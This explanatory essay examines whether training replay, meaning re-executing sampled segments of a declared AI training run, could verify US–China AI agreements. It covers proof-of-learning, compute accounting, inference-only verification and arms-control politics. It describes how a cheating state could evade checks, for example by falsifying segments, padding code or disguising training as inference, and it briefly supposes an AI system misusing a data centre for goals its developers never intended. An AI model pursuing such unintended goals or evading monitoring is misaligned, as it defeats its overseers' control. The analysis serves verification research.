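# Can training replay verify an international AI agreement? The objections and the replies

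## How replay would check a declared training run

Training replay is a proposed way of checking how an AI developer trained a model. The developer keeps detailed records during training. Later, an inspecting party repeats a few randomly chosen stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust, and checks whether each stretch ends in the recorded state. Researchers have proposed it mainly for international agreements in which rival states, such as the United States and China, would accept limits on AI development and each would want proof that the other was keeping to them. So far, such agreements are only proposals, as are most of the methods for checking them.

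A neural network is, for this purpose, a very long list of numbers, its weights. They usually start out random. Training shows the model a small group of examples (a batch), measures how wrong the model's answers are, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made them less wrong. One such shift is a gradient step. In its simplest form it looks like this:

Wₜ₊₁ = Wₜ − η ∇Lₜ

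Here Wₜ stands for all the weights after t steps, Lₜ for the average error on the current batch, ∇Lₜ for the direction in which that error rises fastest, and η for the learning rate, which sets how far each step goes. A large run takes thousands or millions of these steps over weeks or months, on hundreds or thousands of specialised chips. During the run, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model and its training state.

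Replay can work because, as the formula shows, the next weights depend only on the current weights, the batch and the settings. Many training methods also carry forward running averages of past steps, so the checkpoint has to include those. Anyone with a checkpoint, the batches that followed it and the code can therefore rerun training from that checkpoint to the next, without repeating the months before it.

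### Why a state would want to check

It is hard to tell from outside what a data centre is being used for. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, points out that training a model for social benefit and training one for crime use the same hardware and differ at most in the code and the data. Shavit compares this to uranium. The same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material, and since 1970 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has been responsible for verifying which one a country is making.

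Without some check of this kind, restraint looks risky because other countries might not hold back too. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) quotes US Vice President Vance, who answered a question about pausing dangerous AI development by wondering whether China would pause too.

The limits could take many forms. Shavit lists caps on the total computation in a run, rules about what the training data may contain, and limits on how well the finished model may score on tests of dangerous skills. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building very powerful AI under present conditions would most likely kill everyone, has published a draft treaty called *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic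 operations and put runs above 10²² under supervision. The upper limit is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025. A state could evade this limit by reporting 9 × 10²³ operations and performing ten times as many.

### The protocol

Suppose a company has trained a model in 100,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000. The company, or the state responsible for it, is the prover, and the party that checks the run is the verifier. The training between two neighbouring checkpoints is a segment, so this run has 100 segments.

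The prover first declares everything someone would need to repeat the run: the code, the settings (including the random seed, which determines the program's "random" choices), the training data in the order it was used, and the checkpoints. Shavit calls this bundle a training transcript.

A transcript of a leading model is about as secret as anything a company owns, so the prover sends the verifier commitments instead of the transcript itself. A commitment is a hash, a short string that a standard formula computes from a file. Nobody can work back from the string to the file, or feasibly find a second file that gives the same string. The verifier therefore learns nothing about the contents, and the prover can no longer change them. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) requires hashes of the data up front because a dishonest prover could otherwise wait for the verifier's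 questions and then invent data to suit. Shavit would like the prover to commit to settings and batches before training begins, when nobody can know what weights will result. That may not be possible when the model generates its own training data as it goes.

After the prover submits its commitments, the verifier picks a few of the 100 segments at random. The prover can't predict which ones the verifier will pick, so it has to keep accurate records for all of them. The number the verifier should pick depends on the cost of replaying them and on how small a falsification it wants to catch.

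Re-execution happens on a replay cluster, a set of computers with no outside connection. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that the verifier supply and guard the chips so that it can trust the result. The prover would control the room around them, including cables, radio emissions and anything staff take out, so that it can trust that its secrets stay inside. For segment 37, the prover loads the checkpoint from step 36,000, the next thousand batches and the code. The cluster confirms that these match the commitments, then runs the thousand steps.

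Last comes the comparison. The cluster measures the distance between the weights it has just computed, W′, and the weights in the prover's checkpoint for step 37,000, W. The segment passes if

‖W′ − W‖ < ε

where ε is a small tolerance that the parties have agreed on. They need one because the same program with the same inputs can give slightly different numbers on different executions. A larger difference is a mismatch. In either case only the verdict leaves the cluster.

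The verifier must also check the weights a run starts from. If a prover could start from any weights, it could report one long forbidden run as several short permitted ones, each starting where the last had stopped. Shavit proposes that every run generate its initial weights from a known random-number generator and a short seed, which the verifier can check. Jia and colleagues also allow a run to start from an earlier model, which is common practice, but the earlier model then needs its own verified record, and so on back to a random start.

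Once a run passes these checks, the verifier can rely on the transcript and use the same cluster to determine whether the run was legal under the treaty, by checking how many operations it took, whether the data included forbidden material, and how the final model scores. An honestly declared but forbidden run would pass replay and fail at this stage.

### From stolen models to treaties

Jia and colleagues designed the original scheme, "proof-of-learning", for companies rather than treaties. They wanted to help a company prove that a stolen model was its own, and to help developers who outsource training to strangers' computers confirm that the training was done. The scheme uses the record described above, but its verifier recomputes the largest weight changes in each pass through the data, where they expected a low-effort forgery to be easiest to detect. They aimed to make forging a record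 take at least as much work as training the model. Later papers showed that forgers could get past the original checks.

A state cheating on a treaty is better placed to forge a training transcript than the thief Jia and colleagues had in mind. The thief has the finished weights and perhaps the data, but never saw the training. The state did the training itself, knows the true record, and may be willing to spend twice the cost of the run on hiding it. Shavit described this harder problem in 2023 and left it open, but noted that the verifier has an advantage because the prover must commit to its transcript without knowing which tests the verifier will run. The verifier can keep some tests secret, much as the IAEA does not disclose all its methods.

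*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses part of the problem. It adds a way for the developer to commit to its random seed beforehand, and a test based on the fact that models temporarily fit the examples they have just seen unusually well. If a model at step 37,000 doesn't show this effect for the batches just before it, something is wrong with the declaration. In the paper's experiments, these checks caught every attack then known from the proof-of-learning literature. This is encouraging, but Baker and colleagues describe the experimental testing as limited and the whole approach as heuristic, so attacks that nobody has thought of yet could still succeed.

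Even a perfect replay cannot show what a particular chip was doing at a given time, because it confirms only that certain inputs lead to certain weights. A prover could declare a harmless run that replays flawlessly, having used some of its chips for something else during that time.

Shavit's treaty design addresses this by collecting evidence from the chips. At random moments, a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, would pause the chip, copy the piece of the model in its memory and store a hash of the copy. If the prover could predict these moments, it could swap in decoy weights just before each one. A single chip holds only a fragment of a large model, but a fragment is enough. Even with each weight rounded to a single bit, there are far more than 2 to the millionth power possible fragments, so an accidental match is effectively impossible.

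Inspectors would then choose chips at random, confirm the serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read off the hashes. For each hash, the prover would have to produce a transcript that leads to exactly that snapshot, and replay would test the transcript. A snapshot with no transcript would be evidence of a violation. The inspectors would need to find only one chip from each large run, and Shavit estimated that an agency about the size of the IAEA could do this for runs of 10²⁵ operations or more. A register of chip owners, starting at the few factories that can make such chips, would stop the prover from hiding a second stock of chips.

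Shavit acknowledges the design's limits. It does not cover the hundreds of thousands of chips already sold by 2023, many of which lacked the necessary security features. Chips that run climate models and other non-AI work would need an exemption until someone finds a reliable way to distinguish that work from training. The design also requires on-chip logging, which developers and chipmakers have their own reasons to dislike.

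### What replay leaves to other checks

Later long reports on verification kept replay but used it more narrowly. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call it "partial re-running" in their MIRI report, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Data centre operators keep a registry of what their chips do, and a verifier repeats some of the logged work in a data centre that both sides trust. MIRI's plain-language *Summary* of the report, from March 2026, still lists re-running a fraction of the logged activity among the main options. Scher and Thiergart are lukewarm about it, though. They call a mutually trusted data centre "a tall order", and they count the need for access to code as a major downside, since such code could one day be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. For an agreement that had to start soon, they see more promise in limiting how fast small groups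 of chips can exchange data.

Baker and colleagues place "partial workload re-execution" within a scheme of six layers, from security features in the chips to whistleblower programmes, each of which should be able to catch a violation independently. More useful here is the way they split up the task. Whether a declared run happened as described is one question, and whether there were other runs that nobody declared is another. Each of the two divides again:

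| What the verifier needs to know | Main means of finding out |
|---|---|
| Did the declared run happen as described? | Replay |
| Did the declared run obey the rules? | Tests on the declared model, data and code |
| Did known data centres do anything else? | Power meters, network taps, on-chip logging |
| Are there hidden data centres? | Chip tracking, intelligence work, whistleblowers |

Replay answers the first question and supplies reliable material for the second. It also helps with the third, through what Baker and colleagues call compute accounting. The verifier adds up the work in all the declared runs, estimates how many chip-hours it should have taken, and compares that estimate with the chip-hours that meters recorded. Suppose the declared runs total 10²⁴ operations, on chips that can do at most 10¹⁵ operations a second and reach 40% of that in efficient training. Those runs should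 have taken about 690,000 chip-hours. If the meters recorded a million, roughly 310,000 are unexplained, which is enough for a secret run of 4.4 × 10²³ operations, more than it took to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model.

The sum works only if the declared runs are real, because a prover could otherwise fill the gap with work that it never did. Replay is used to check that they are real. But a prover might pad its declared code with pointless computation that it never runs, and Baker and colleagues rate this as the hardest such trick to counter.

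Evidence about known data centres can come from network traffic instead of the chips. Cankaya and colleagues would put network taps, devices that fingerprint passing data, on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A verifier could later challenge any fingerprint, and the prover would have to produce the matching data for replay in a secure cluster. The taps would make it hard to get the results of a secret run out of the building unnoticed, though they would not stop the run itself.

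Replay doesn't help with hidden data centres, because there is no declared run to replay. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as dangerous models need less computing power. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. They report that the research group Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company, so the other 4.5 million could include a good deal of hidden capacity. MIRI's draft treaty would move every cluster larger than 16 H100s into declared facilities, but according to its commentary, even this may not be enough against a state that sabotages its own count.

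Koopmanschap and Barten also compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that three include rerunning declared work. Two of those three share an author, Aaron Scher of MIRI, so replay is hardly a consensus choice. Koopmanschap and Barten include replay in a set of measures they consider sufficient for monitored facilities, but their confidence rests partly on the cruder option of cutting the power if monitoring leaves doubts.

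There are five main objections to replay, even for the one question it is meant to answer. First, repeating the computation and storing enormous checkpoints would be expensive. Second, an honest run may not repeat closely enough to distinguish it from a false one, especially if it crashed, restarted or changed its code halfway. Third, developers and chipmakers may refuse to have their work recorded. Fourth, states would have to admit inspectors and accept their findings when a result is in dispute. Fifth, all of this would take time to build and might not be ready in time for an agreement.

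## The case that replay is practical, and the case for starting with inference

Advocates of replay think it could work well enough to deter a state from cheating, because a state that cheats has a lot to lose if the others find out. Few of them think it would catch every violation.

Cankaya (2026) makes this case in detail in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Cankaya, a researcher at MIRI and first author on the network-tap proposal, published the paper as a working draft and asked specialists to point out mistakes. Cankaya pessimistically assumes that the prover and the verifier are rival states with the best hackers in the world, and that each works closely with all of its own companies.

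### Why a modest chance of detection might be enough

With opponents like these, it is natural to think that verification has to make secret computation impossible. Cankaya disagrees. A state that no longer cared what the others thought could simply leave the agreement. One that cheats wants to remain a member in good standing while the others hold back, so it has to avoid detection every single time. Cryptographers call this kind of opponent a covert adversary. In the model, which Cankaya takes from Aumann and Lindell's *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, cheating does not pay when

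p × C > G

Here p is the chance of detection, C is what exposure would cost the cheater, and G is what the cheater expects to gain.

Suppose a prover falsifies 10 of the 100 segments in a declared run, and the verifier replays five. The verifier has about a 42% chance of replaying at least one false segment, so the prover should expect to lose by cheating if the loss from exposure is more than about 2.4 times the gain. If falsifying one segment is enough for the prover, the chance drops to 5%, and the loss from exposure would have to be more than 20 times the gain. The verifier then needs to replay more segments or make each one too short to hide much in.

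How well this works depends on numbers nobody knows. The prize for cheating might be the first superintelligent AI, and a government might accept almost any value of C if it expected that AI to settle its rivalries for good. Part of Cankaya's answer is that the system should make evasion either very likely to be detected or too small to matter. But the draft doesn't specify how large a secret project would have to be to matter.

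The useful value of p is also smaller than it looks, because a mismatch doesn't show that someone cheated. Cankaya points out that a check could fail because a cosmic ray flipped a bit, or because the checking software handled an unusual case incorrectly. If other states would blame the prover for only one mismatch in five, the 42% above falls to about 8%. If they treated every mismatch as a violation, false alarms would soon wreck the agreement. The parties would need to agree in advance on a procedure for investigating mismatches, which the draft doesn't include.

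Deterrence also depends on the cheater caring about the consequences. That is a fair assumption about a government, but less so about an AI system that is misusing the data centre to pursue goals its developers never intended. Cankaya's threat model covers only states and companies.

### Recording first, checking later

The second part of the case is that a verifier doesn't have to understand a data centre's activity as it happens. Cankaya separates collecting the evidence from judging it. The network taps run around the clock and are deliberately simple. Nobody can reprogram them, and they can't distinguish a chat message from a file transfer. Both sides store the taps' hashes. The prover keeps the data itself, along with a list of what each stretch of traffic was, such as the answer to a particular request.

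Checking can wait for days or years. If the verifier challenges a hash and the matching data is missing or altered, the prover fails at once. Otherwise, two sets of computers, one trusted by each side, work out what the traffic was and repeat the computation that supposedly produced it, in a sealed room at the prover's site. If the result differs from the recorded one, an investigation follows. If the two sets of computers disagree, no verdict is released and there is also an investigation.

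The delay helps the verifier. A prover who can fool today's software must also fool whatever software the verifier runs on the same stored records in three years. For the same reason, anti-doping agencies keep athletes' samples for years.

The equipment could also go into existing data centres. Shavit's design relied on chips with secure firmware, and new chips take years to design, make and install. Even then, one state could hardly be sure the other had not tampered with them. Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip by changing only the traces of other elements mixed into its silicon. They added no circuits and left the layout alone, so the change was nearly impossible to see even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely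 simple chips.

Cankaya would therefore have both states trust only parts that are simple enough to inspect, rather than chips. One such part is a fibre splitter, which at its simplest is two strands of glass fused together so that light in one also enters the other. For anything more complicated, each state would bring its own machine and compare its output with the other's. The aim is a system that engineers could assemble from existing products and install within weeks or months, at a small fraction of the cost of the AI hardware. Nobody has yet shown that a complete system can meet these goals.

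Cankaya's choice of which network to tap matters a lot for training. In a large data centre, the back-end network connects the AI chips to one another and carries enormous amounts of data between them during training. The front-end network brings in requests and sends out answers. Cankaya would tap the front end, because back-end traffic is much heavier and more expensive to record. Almost everything leaving a group of servers must then be reproducible from what went in. Reproducing a chat answer takes a moment, but reproducing a checkpoint means repeating all the training since the last state that the taps recorded, which could be hours or weeks of work for thousands of chips.

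### Several imperfect checks

Supporters also point out that replay wouldn't have to catch every violation by itself. If three checks each have a 40% chance of detecting a violation, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification for this reason, three technical and three dependent on people. If a prover used a flaw in the replay software to hide a violation, one of its own engineers might still report it.

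Cankaya concedes that a state could build a copy of the verification system and practise attacks on it in secret. But an attack on the real system would have to get past every layer on every attempt.

The 78% depends on the layers being independent, though, and the technical layers currently share a weakness, which is that most of them are unfinished. Baker and colleagues themselves found that states could probably get around the technical layers until researchers have made substantial progress on a long list of problems, and that engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices. An agreement signed soon would have to rely on the human layers. Their report therefore supports the claim that replay could become part of a reliable system much more than the claim that replay is ready.

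Even the eventual system would have a limited scope, because Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for months and deliberately exclude smaller ones. If developers learn to train dangerous models with much less hardware, even good verification layers around the large data centres will not help.

### Checking inference before training

Some people accept most of this argument but would start with inference-only verification and leave the replay of training for later. Inference means using a finished model, for instance to answer a question, without changing its weights. Data centres could keep running models from an approved list, but all training would stop until the parties had a way to verify it.

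The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* follows this order. The research group is known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a race to build AI smarter than humans ends in disaster, and *AI 2040* describes what the group would like to happen instead. In 2029 the United States and China agree to stop racing, and they put off superintelligence until 2040. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) explained that without a deal, superintelligence would have arrived in the scenario in 2030. That leaves very little time to build anything complicated, which is a good reason to begin with whatever is easiest to check.

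The plan would also require data centres that train frontier models to publish what they were doing, including their training methods, while those that serve customers would stay private. This would make training easier to verify than under a plan that let developers keep their methods secret.

### Why inference is easier to check

To repeat one answer, a verifier needs the model, the code and the input text. The model and code are the same for every request, so the verifier can check once that they are on the approved list. The text takes up little space, since a million tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) would fill several novels but need only about 2 megabytes. Repeating a training run on a trillion tokens would take about a million times as much data and computation as processing those million tokens, and developers now train leading models on 30 to 100 trillion.

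If a developer tried to disguise training as inference by cutting it into pieces as small as a chat, a second difference between the two would help reveal it. Inference needs no lasting memory of earlier work, so the thousandth answer can start from exactly the same weights as the first. A disguised training step would need the training state left by the previous step as an extra input. For Kimi K3, a very large Chinese model, that state would take up roughly 10 to 20 terabytes, five to ten million times the size of a million-token text.

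Reuter and colleagues (2026) turn this gap into a test. They call a workload compartmentalised if the prover can divide its recorded traffic into pairs of inputs and outputs, (xᵢ, yᵢ), such that every pair satisfies

size(xᵢ) < a,  size(yᵢ) < b,  compute(xᵢ → yᵢ) ≤ c

The model and code stay frozen throughout. The parties choose the limits a, b and c so that a long conversation fits within them but a training step does not. The prover then replays a random sample of the pairs to show that each output follows from its small input.

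This test spares the verifier from reading the code. Otherwise, the verifier would have to decide whether a program trains a model while the prover did its best to disguise the training. Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, rules out any method that would get this right for every program. Because the test uses only sizes and results, the replay could also run on the prover's own machines, with less danger to its secrets. It is still unclear whether such limits can exclude every kind of training. For example, a developer could train a small add-on to the model instead of all its weights, and the state would then be far smaller than 10 terabytes.

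Sampling works well here too. Suppose the replay computers have 1% of the data centre's capacity, and each computation takes ten times as much computing to replay as to run. The verifier can then check one computation in 1,000. A prover that ran 1,000 forbidden computations would have a 37% chance that none of them was checked, and with 5,000 the chance would fall below 1%. Each computation has to stay within the limit c, so even a few thousand of them amount to little computing in total. A training run that consists of 100 long segments gives the verifier far fewer computations to sample, and each takes much more computing to replay.

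The third difference is network traffic. A rack of chips serving a language model may need to send and receive only a few megabytes a second. During ordinary training, the chips exchange gradients, the corrections to every weight in the model, after each step. Suppose an agreement removed the back-end network and capped the front end at 10 megabytes a second for each rack. At one byte per weight, the gradient for a model with a trillion weights is a terabyte, so sending it once would take about 28 hours, while a normal training step might take ten seconds. Experiments on AI chips in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* confirm that bandwidth limits can separate training from inference.

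The limits are less effective against training methods that need less communication. Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion weights, was trained on 20 groups of chips that exchanged updates only once every 30 steps and compressed them 146-fold. If the same method worked for a model with a trillion weights, the groups would compute for five minutes, then take about 45 minutes to exchange updates under the cap. Training would be roughly ten times slower, which would hinder a cheating state but hardly stop it. The method may not work at that size, since a frontier data centre would need thousands of groups instead of 20. Still, a ban on training probably can't depend on these limits alone.

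How much training needs to be slowed depends on how much computing power is hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that hidden computers might make up as little as 0.1% of the world's total, though this is the optimistic end of its range. In that case, once the checks had slowed training at monitored sites by a factor of 1,000, the hidden computers could do about as much training as the monitored ones, and slowing the monitored sites further would achieve little. A tenfold slowdown is far short of that, so the plan combines bandwidth limits with replay and regular wiping of the chips' memory, so that a partly trained model has nowhere to accumulate.

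### What inference checks could miss

Inference can also help with training that happens somewhere else. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers train leading models, the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that score well. Producing those attempts is inference, so a monitored data centre could generate them in bulk with an approved model, and a much smaller hidden one could use them to update the weights. The hidden site would then be more dangerous than you would expect from its share of the world's chips. Replay might confirm that every attempt came from an approved model without revealing what the attempts were for.

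*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) offers more direct evidence that checking inference is difficult. It rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or control the use of finished models. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but none is rated adequate against a highly capable state that runs the data centre itself, which is the opponent an agreement between rivals has to assume. The ratings suggest that starting with inference would also take a good deal of research. They don't show that inference checks can't work, because they describe only the technology as of September 2026.

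A halt on training would not stop other kinds of progress. Ansari notes that capabilities increasingly come from what developers do with a finished model, such as giving it more time to think or connecting it to tools. Researchers could also keep inventing better training methods during the halt, even without using them. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, calls the result a software overhang. When training resumed, developers could apply all these improvements at once, and capabilities might jump. Lifland, who is also at the AI Futures Project, therefore proposes that auditors check how much computing power companies devote to AI research of every kind.

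### A training halt or limited training

Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, published on 1 December, replies to the inference-first view. Lui warns against placing all or most of the technical and political bets on inference, and sees support growing for putting inference first, with *AI 2040* as an example. Lui accepts that inference-only verification is useful and doesn't ask the field to rush into training verification. Lui writes that training verification is arguably harder but would allow some training to continue.

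This is more than a question of which research to fund first, because the available checks determine which agreements are possible:

| Agreement | What large data centres may do | What the verifier has to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Nothing | The computers are off |
| Training halt | Run approved models | Nothing but approved models ran |
| Limited training | Run approved models, and train within agreed limits | Declared training happened as described and kept to the limits, and nothing else ran |

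With today's tools, even the middle row may be out of reach. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a pause on training agreed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Inference checks would allow data centres to reopen for customers, which would make a halt much easier to tolerate.

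But many of the agreements under discussion belong in the bottom row. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would permit supervised training below its upper limit. An inspectorate that could verify only inference could not tell a permitted training run from a forbidden one, so it would have to ban both or trust the developer.

AI companies have also shown more interest in slowing training than in stopping it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, disagrees and would pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Developers could keep training as long as their models didn't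 become too good at predicting text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think such a limit would help but would be easy to game. They point out that a developer could build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z and so predicted ordinary text badly.

Even the AI Futures Project's near-term proposal is a cap. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) suggest that from January 2027 companies use no more than 15% of their computing power to make AI more capable, with independent auditors checking the figures. They estimate that this would delay an explosive acceleration of AI progress by about a year, and they would use that time to set up something more durable, such as the 2040 plan. If the company cooperates, an auditor can check a cap like this without replaying any training.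 A rival state would want stronger evidence that the work a company labelled as safety research really was safety research.

The best argument for starting with inference is that a halt to training would give governments time to develop better verification. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, strict inference checks might hold training back for a year or more. Cankaya also proposed, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, that demonstrations of the taps begin with inference. Little of the work on inference would be wasted, since taps, stored commitments and secure replay rooms would also be useful for checking training.

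Inference checks would not provide a way to repeat a long training run closely enough to judge it. If researchers put that problem aside until a halt had begun, the halt would have to last until they solved it, and governments would face more pressure each month to let training resume unverified. Lui's warning seems right on this point. An agreement could start with inference, but research on replaying training would have to continue in the meantime.

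## The case that politics is the main obstacle

Even if researchers learn to replay training reliably, rival states may not let each other do it. Many arms-control specialists expect this to be the harder problem, because governments have often turned down inspections that would have worked.

### Why states refuse inspections

The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its militaries in 2016. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, the political scientists Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why two rivals seldom agree to cut back, even though both could spend less and keep the same balance of power. They argue that the usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat in secret, doesn't fully explain this, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in. With enough access, the inspectors would notice cheating at once, and neither side would have to trust the other.

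Their own explanation is that inspections can make the inspected state less secure. A state will only hold back if it has a good chance of detecting its rival's violations. Where satellites and spies can't provide that, it needs inspectors inside the rival's territory. But inspectors who can find a banned weapon can also find weak defences, or learn the layout of a base that their government might want to bomb, and that government can't credibly promise to ignore what it learns. An agreement is therefore possible only if some level of access would reassure one side without endangering the other.

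Coe and Vaynman turn this into a model in which one state might arm secretly and another monitors it. If we leave out their discount for time, an agreement deters cheating when

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret weapons programme succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the monitor detects an unfinished programme in that period. S is the largest reward the monitor can offer for compliance, G is what success would be worth to the cheater compared with punishment, and k is the cost of the programme. The cheater loses the reward if the monitor detects the programme or if the programme succeeds, because success reveals it to everyone.

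If G is five times S and k is a twentieth of S, τ has to be at least 39% when λ is 10% and at least 94% when λ is 20%. A rival that could finish quickly therefore needs much closer watching.

Cankaya's condition for deterrence, p × C > G, also sets a minimum chance of detection. Coe and Vaynman add a maximum, so that an agreement needs

τ_min ≤ τ ≤ τ_max

Above τ_max, the monitoring state would learn so much that it would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. If τ_min is higher than τ_max, no inspection scheme will satisfy both sides.

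Iraq is their most striking case. It had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces. The palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme, but Saddam also lived in them while the United States was helping his opponents try to overthrow him, and the CIA had already placed agents in inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons, and in 2003 the United States invaded. A state that refuses to show its training records might likewise be complying with the agreement and only want to keep the records secret.

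Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft. A battleship took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies and newspapers could verify the treaties without inspectors. Factories that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers, and only inspectors could have kept track of that. Britain refused to admit them, partly because they would have discovered how low its military stocks were. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40% of all arms-control agreements have no oversight and calls this a political choice, but the naval treaties suggest that some lack it because the parties could see enough without it.

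### When the evidence is the secret

Replay looks like a bad case for this theory because the evidence, a training transcript, is itself the secret. At Saddam's palaces, the secrets were only in the same buildings as the possible evidence. A rival with the transcript could train the same model or improve on it, so a leak could give the verifier's country the capability that the agreement was supposed to limit.

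The checks around replay would also reveal sensitive information. Daley (2026), the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, points out in *Proving the Negative* that a monitor who examined chip inventories, network traffic and utilisation could learn how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Daley places large AI data centres somewhere between missile silos, which are easy to recognise from above, and biotechnology fermenters, which can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons.

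But the theory also suggests a solution. In the early 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating over intermediate-range missiles, many of them on mobile launchers that satellites could not follow. The Americans demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they could not allow Soviet inspectors the same access to their own sensitive factories. They later proposed access to a single missile factory, with a sensor that would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. The Soviet Union could still have hidden some violations, but both sides judged the risk acceptable and signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in 1987.

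A replay cluster that releases only a verdict would do the same job as the sensor. If it worked perfectly, it would leak nothing useful and τ would have no maximum. Coe and Vaynman show that in this case the two states in their model always reach an agreement, however tempting it is to cheat. The political objection to replay is partly an engineering problem, because its strength depends on how well the cluster prevents leaks.

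Coe and Vaynman's result doesn't fully apply to AI. In their basic model, a state that complies never sets off an alarm. Replay could produce false alarms, and they note that agreements become harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely.

Weapons cost money, so a state that stops building them saves k. But a leading AI model can earn money for its owner, which would make k negative. If we set k to minus a fifth of S in the example above, the required chance of detection rises from 39% to 67% (for λ of 10%), and S would probably shrink as well. Coe and Vaynman say that their model doesn't capture agreements that restrict valuable civilian activity. They mention that the interwar powers could have made air and land forces easy to verify by banning all motor vehicles, but that would have been very expensive.

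The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, makes a broader version of this complaint. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability, that states compete for it through chips, factories, talent and energy, and that arms control was never designed for this kind of competition. Replay does give inspectors individual training runs to check, but it doesn't make states more willing to give up what those runs produce.

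### How much doubt to accept

In early 1963, American and Soviet negotiators were trying to ban all nuclear tests. Seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would have had to visit some of the suspicious sites. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three visits a year, and the Americans wanted seven. According to Daley, both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government could tolerate, rather than the results of measurement. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and other matters, and the talks failed. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

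The parties to a replay agreement would have to agree on a similar number. In the earlier example, 10 of a run's 100 segments are false. A verifier that replays three segments has a 27% chance of picking at least one of the false ones, and one that replays seven has a 53% chance. Governments would have to judge whether 27% is enough, because that can't be calculated.

Opponents of an agreement can take advantage of this. Daley, drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, describes a dispute over whether a state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity. It could, but how well this worked would depend on the geology, the construction, and what other traces the cheater left. Opponents of the test ban assumed that everything would go well for the cheater and argued that any remaining possibility of cheating was disqualifying. Supporters stressed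 how difficult the trick would be. Both sides had technical arguments, but neither side's standard followed from the science. A newly published attack on replay software could lead to the same kind of dispute.

But the comparison makes AI verification look more mature than it is. Seismologists knew roughly what their instruments could detect, and Daley accepts that such evidence limits what politicians can reasonably claim. Replay has had so little experimental testing that governments don't yet have comparable figures for how often it would pass a false segment or fail an honest one. They can hardly bargain over three inspections or seven until they know how reliable an inspection would be.

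### How better monitoring could backfire

Daley's central claim is that improving one part of AI verification can make another part worse. The example is an agreement under which the United States and China would declare every large training run in advance and let the other side monitor it, but could still train what they liked. Suppose the verifier gets better software for analysing the monitoring data. The software may detect more undeclared runs, but it may also reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments, or how reliable the inspected state's chips are. The inspected state then holds back some of its data, which leaves the verifier with more doubt. Politicians in the verifier's country cite that doubt and demand stricter inspections, and the inspected state becomes more worried about spying.

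In Coe and Vaynman's terms, better analysis makes an agreement easier by letting the verifier reach the necessary chance of detection with less access, but it also makes an agreement harder by letting the verifier learn more secrets from whatever access it has. Daley shows that the harmful effect is plausible. Whether it would usually outweigh the helpful one is an empirical question that probably depends on how much raw data leaves the inspected site.

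Part of the argument applies to Cankaya's plan to record first and check later. Future software may expose a cheater, but Daley points out that it could also extract an honest state's secrets from data that looks harmless today. Cankaya's design limits this danger by giving the verifier only hashes, though their number and timing might still reveal something.

Late checking also means that inspectors may discover a forbidden run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. In that case, Daley writes, the agreement "provides information, not a warning". This matters less if the main purpose is to deter cheating, but a state that wanted time to respond would have to insist on replaying segments during the run.

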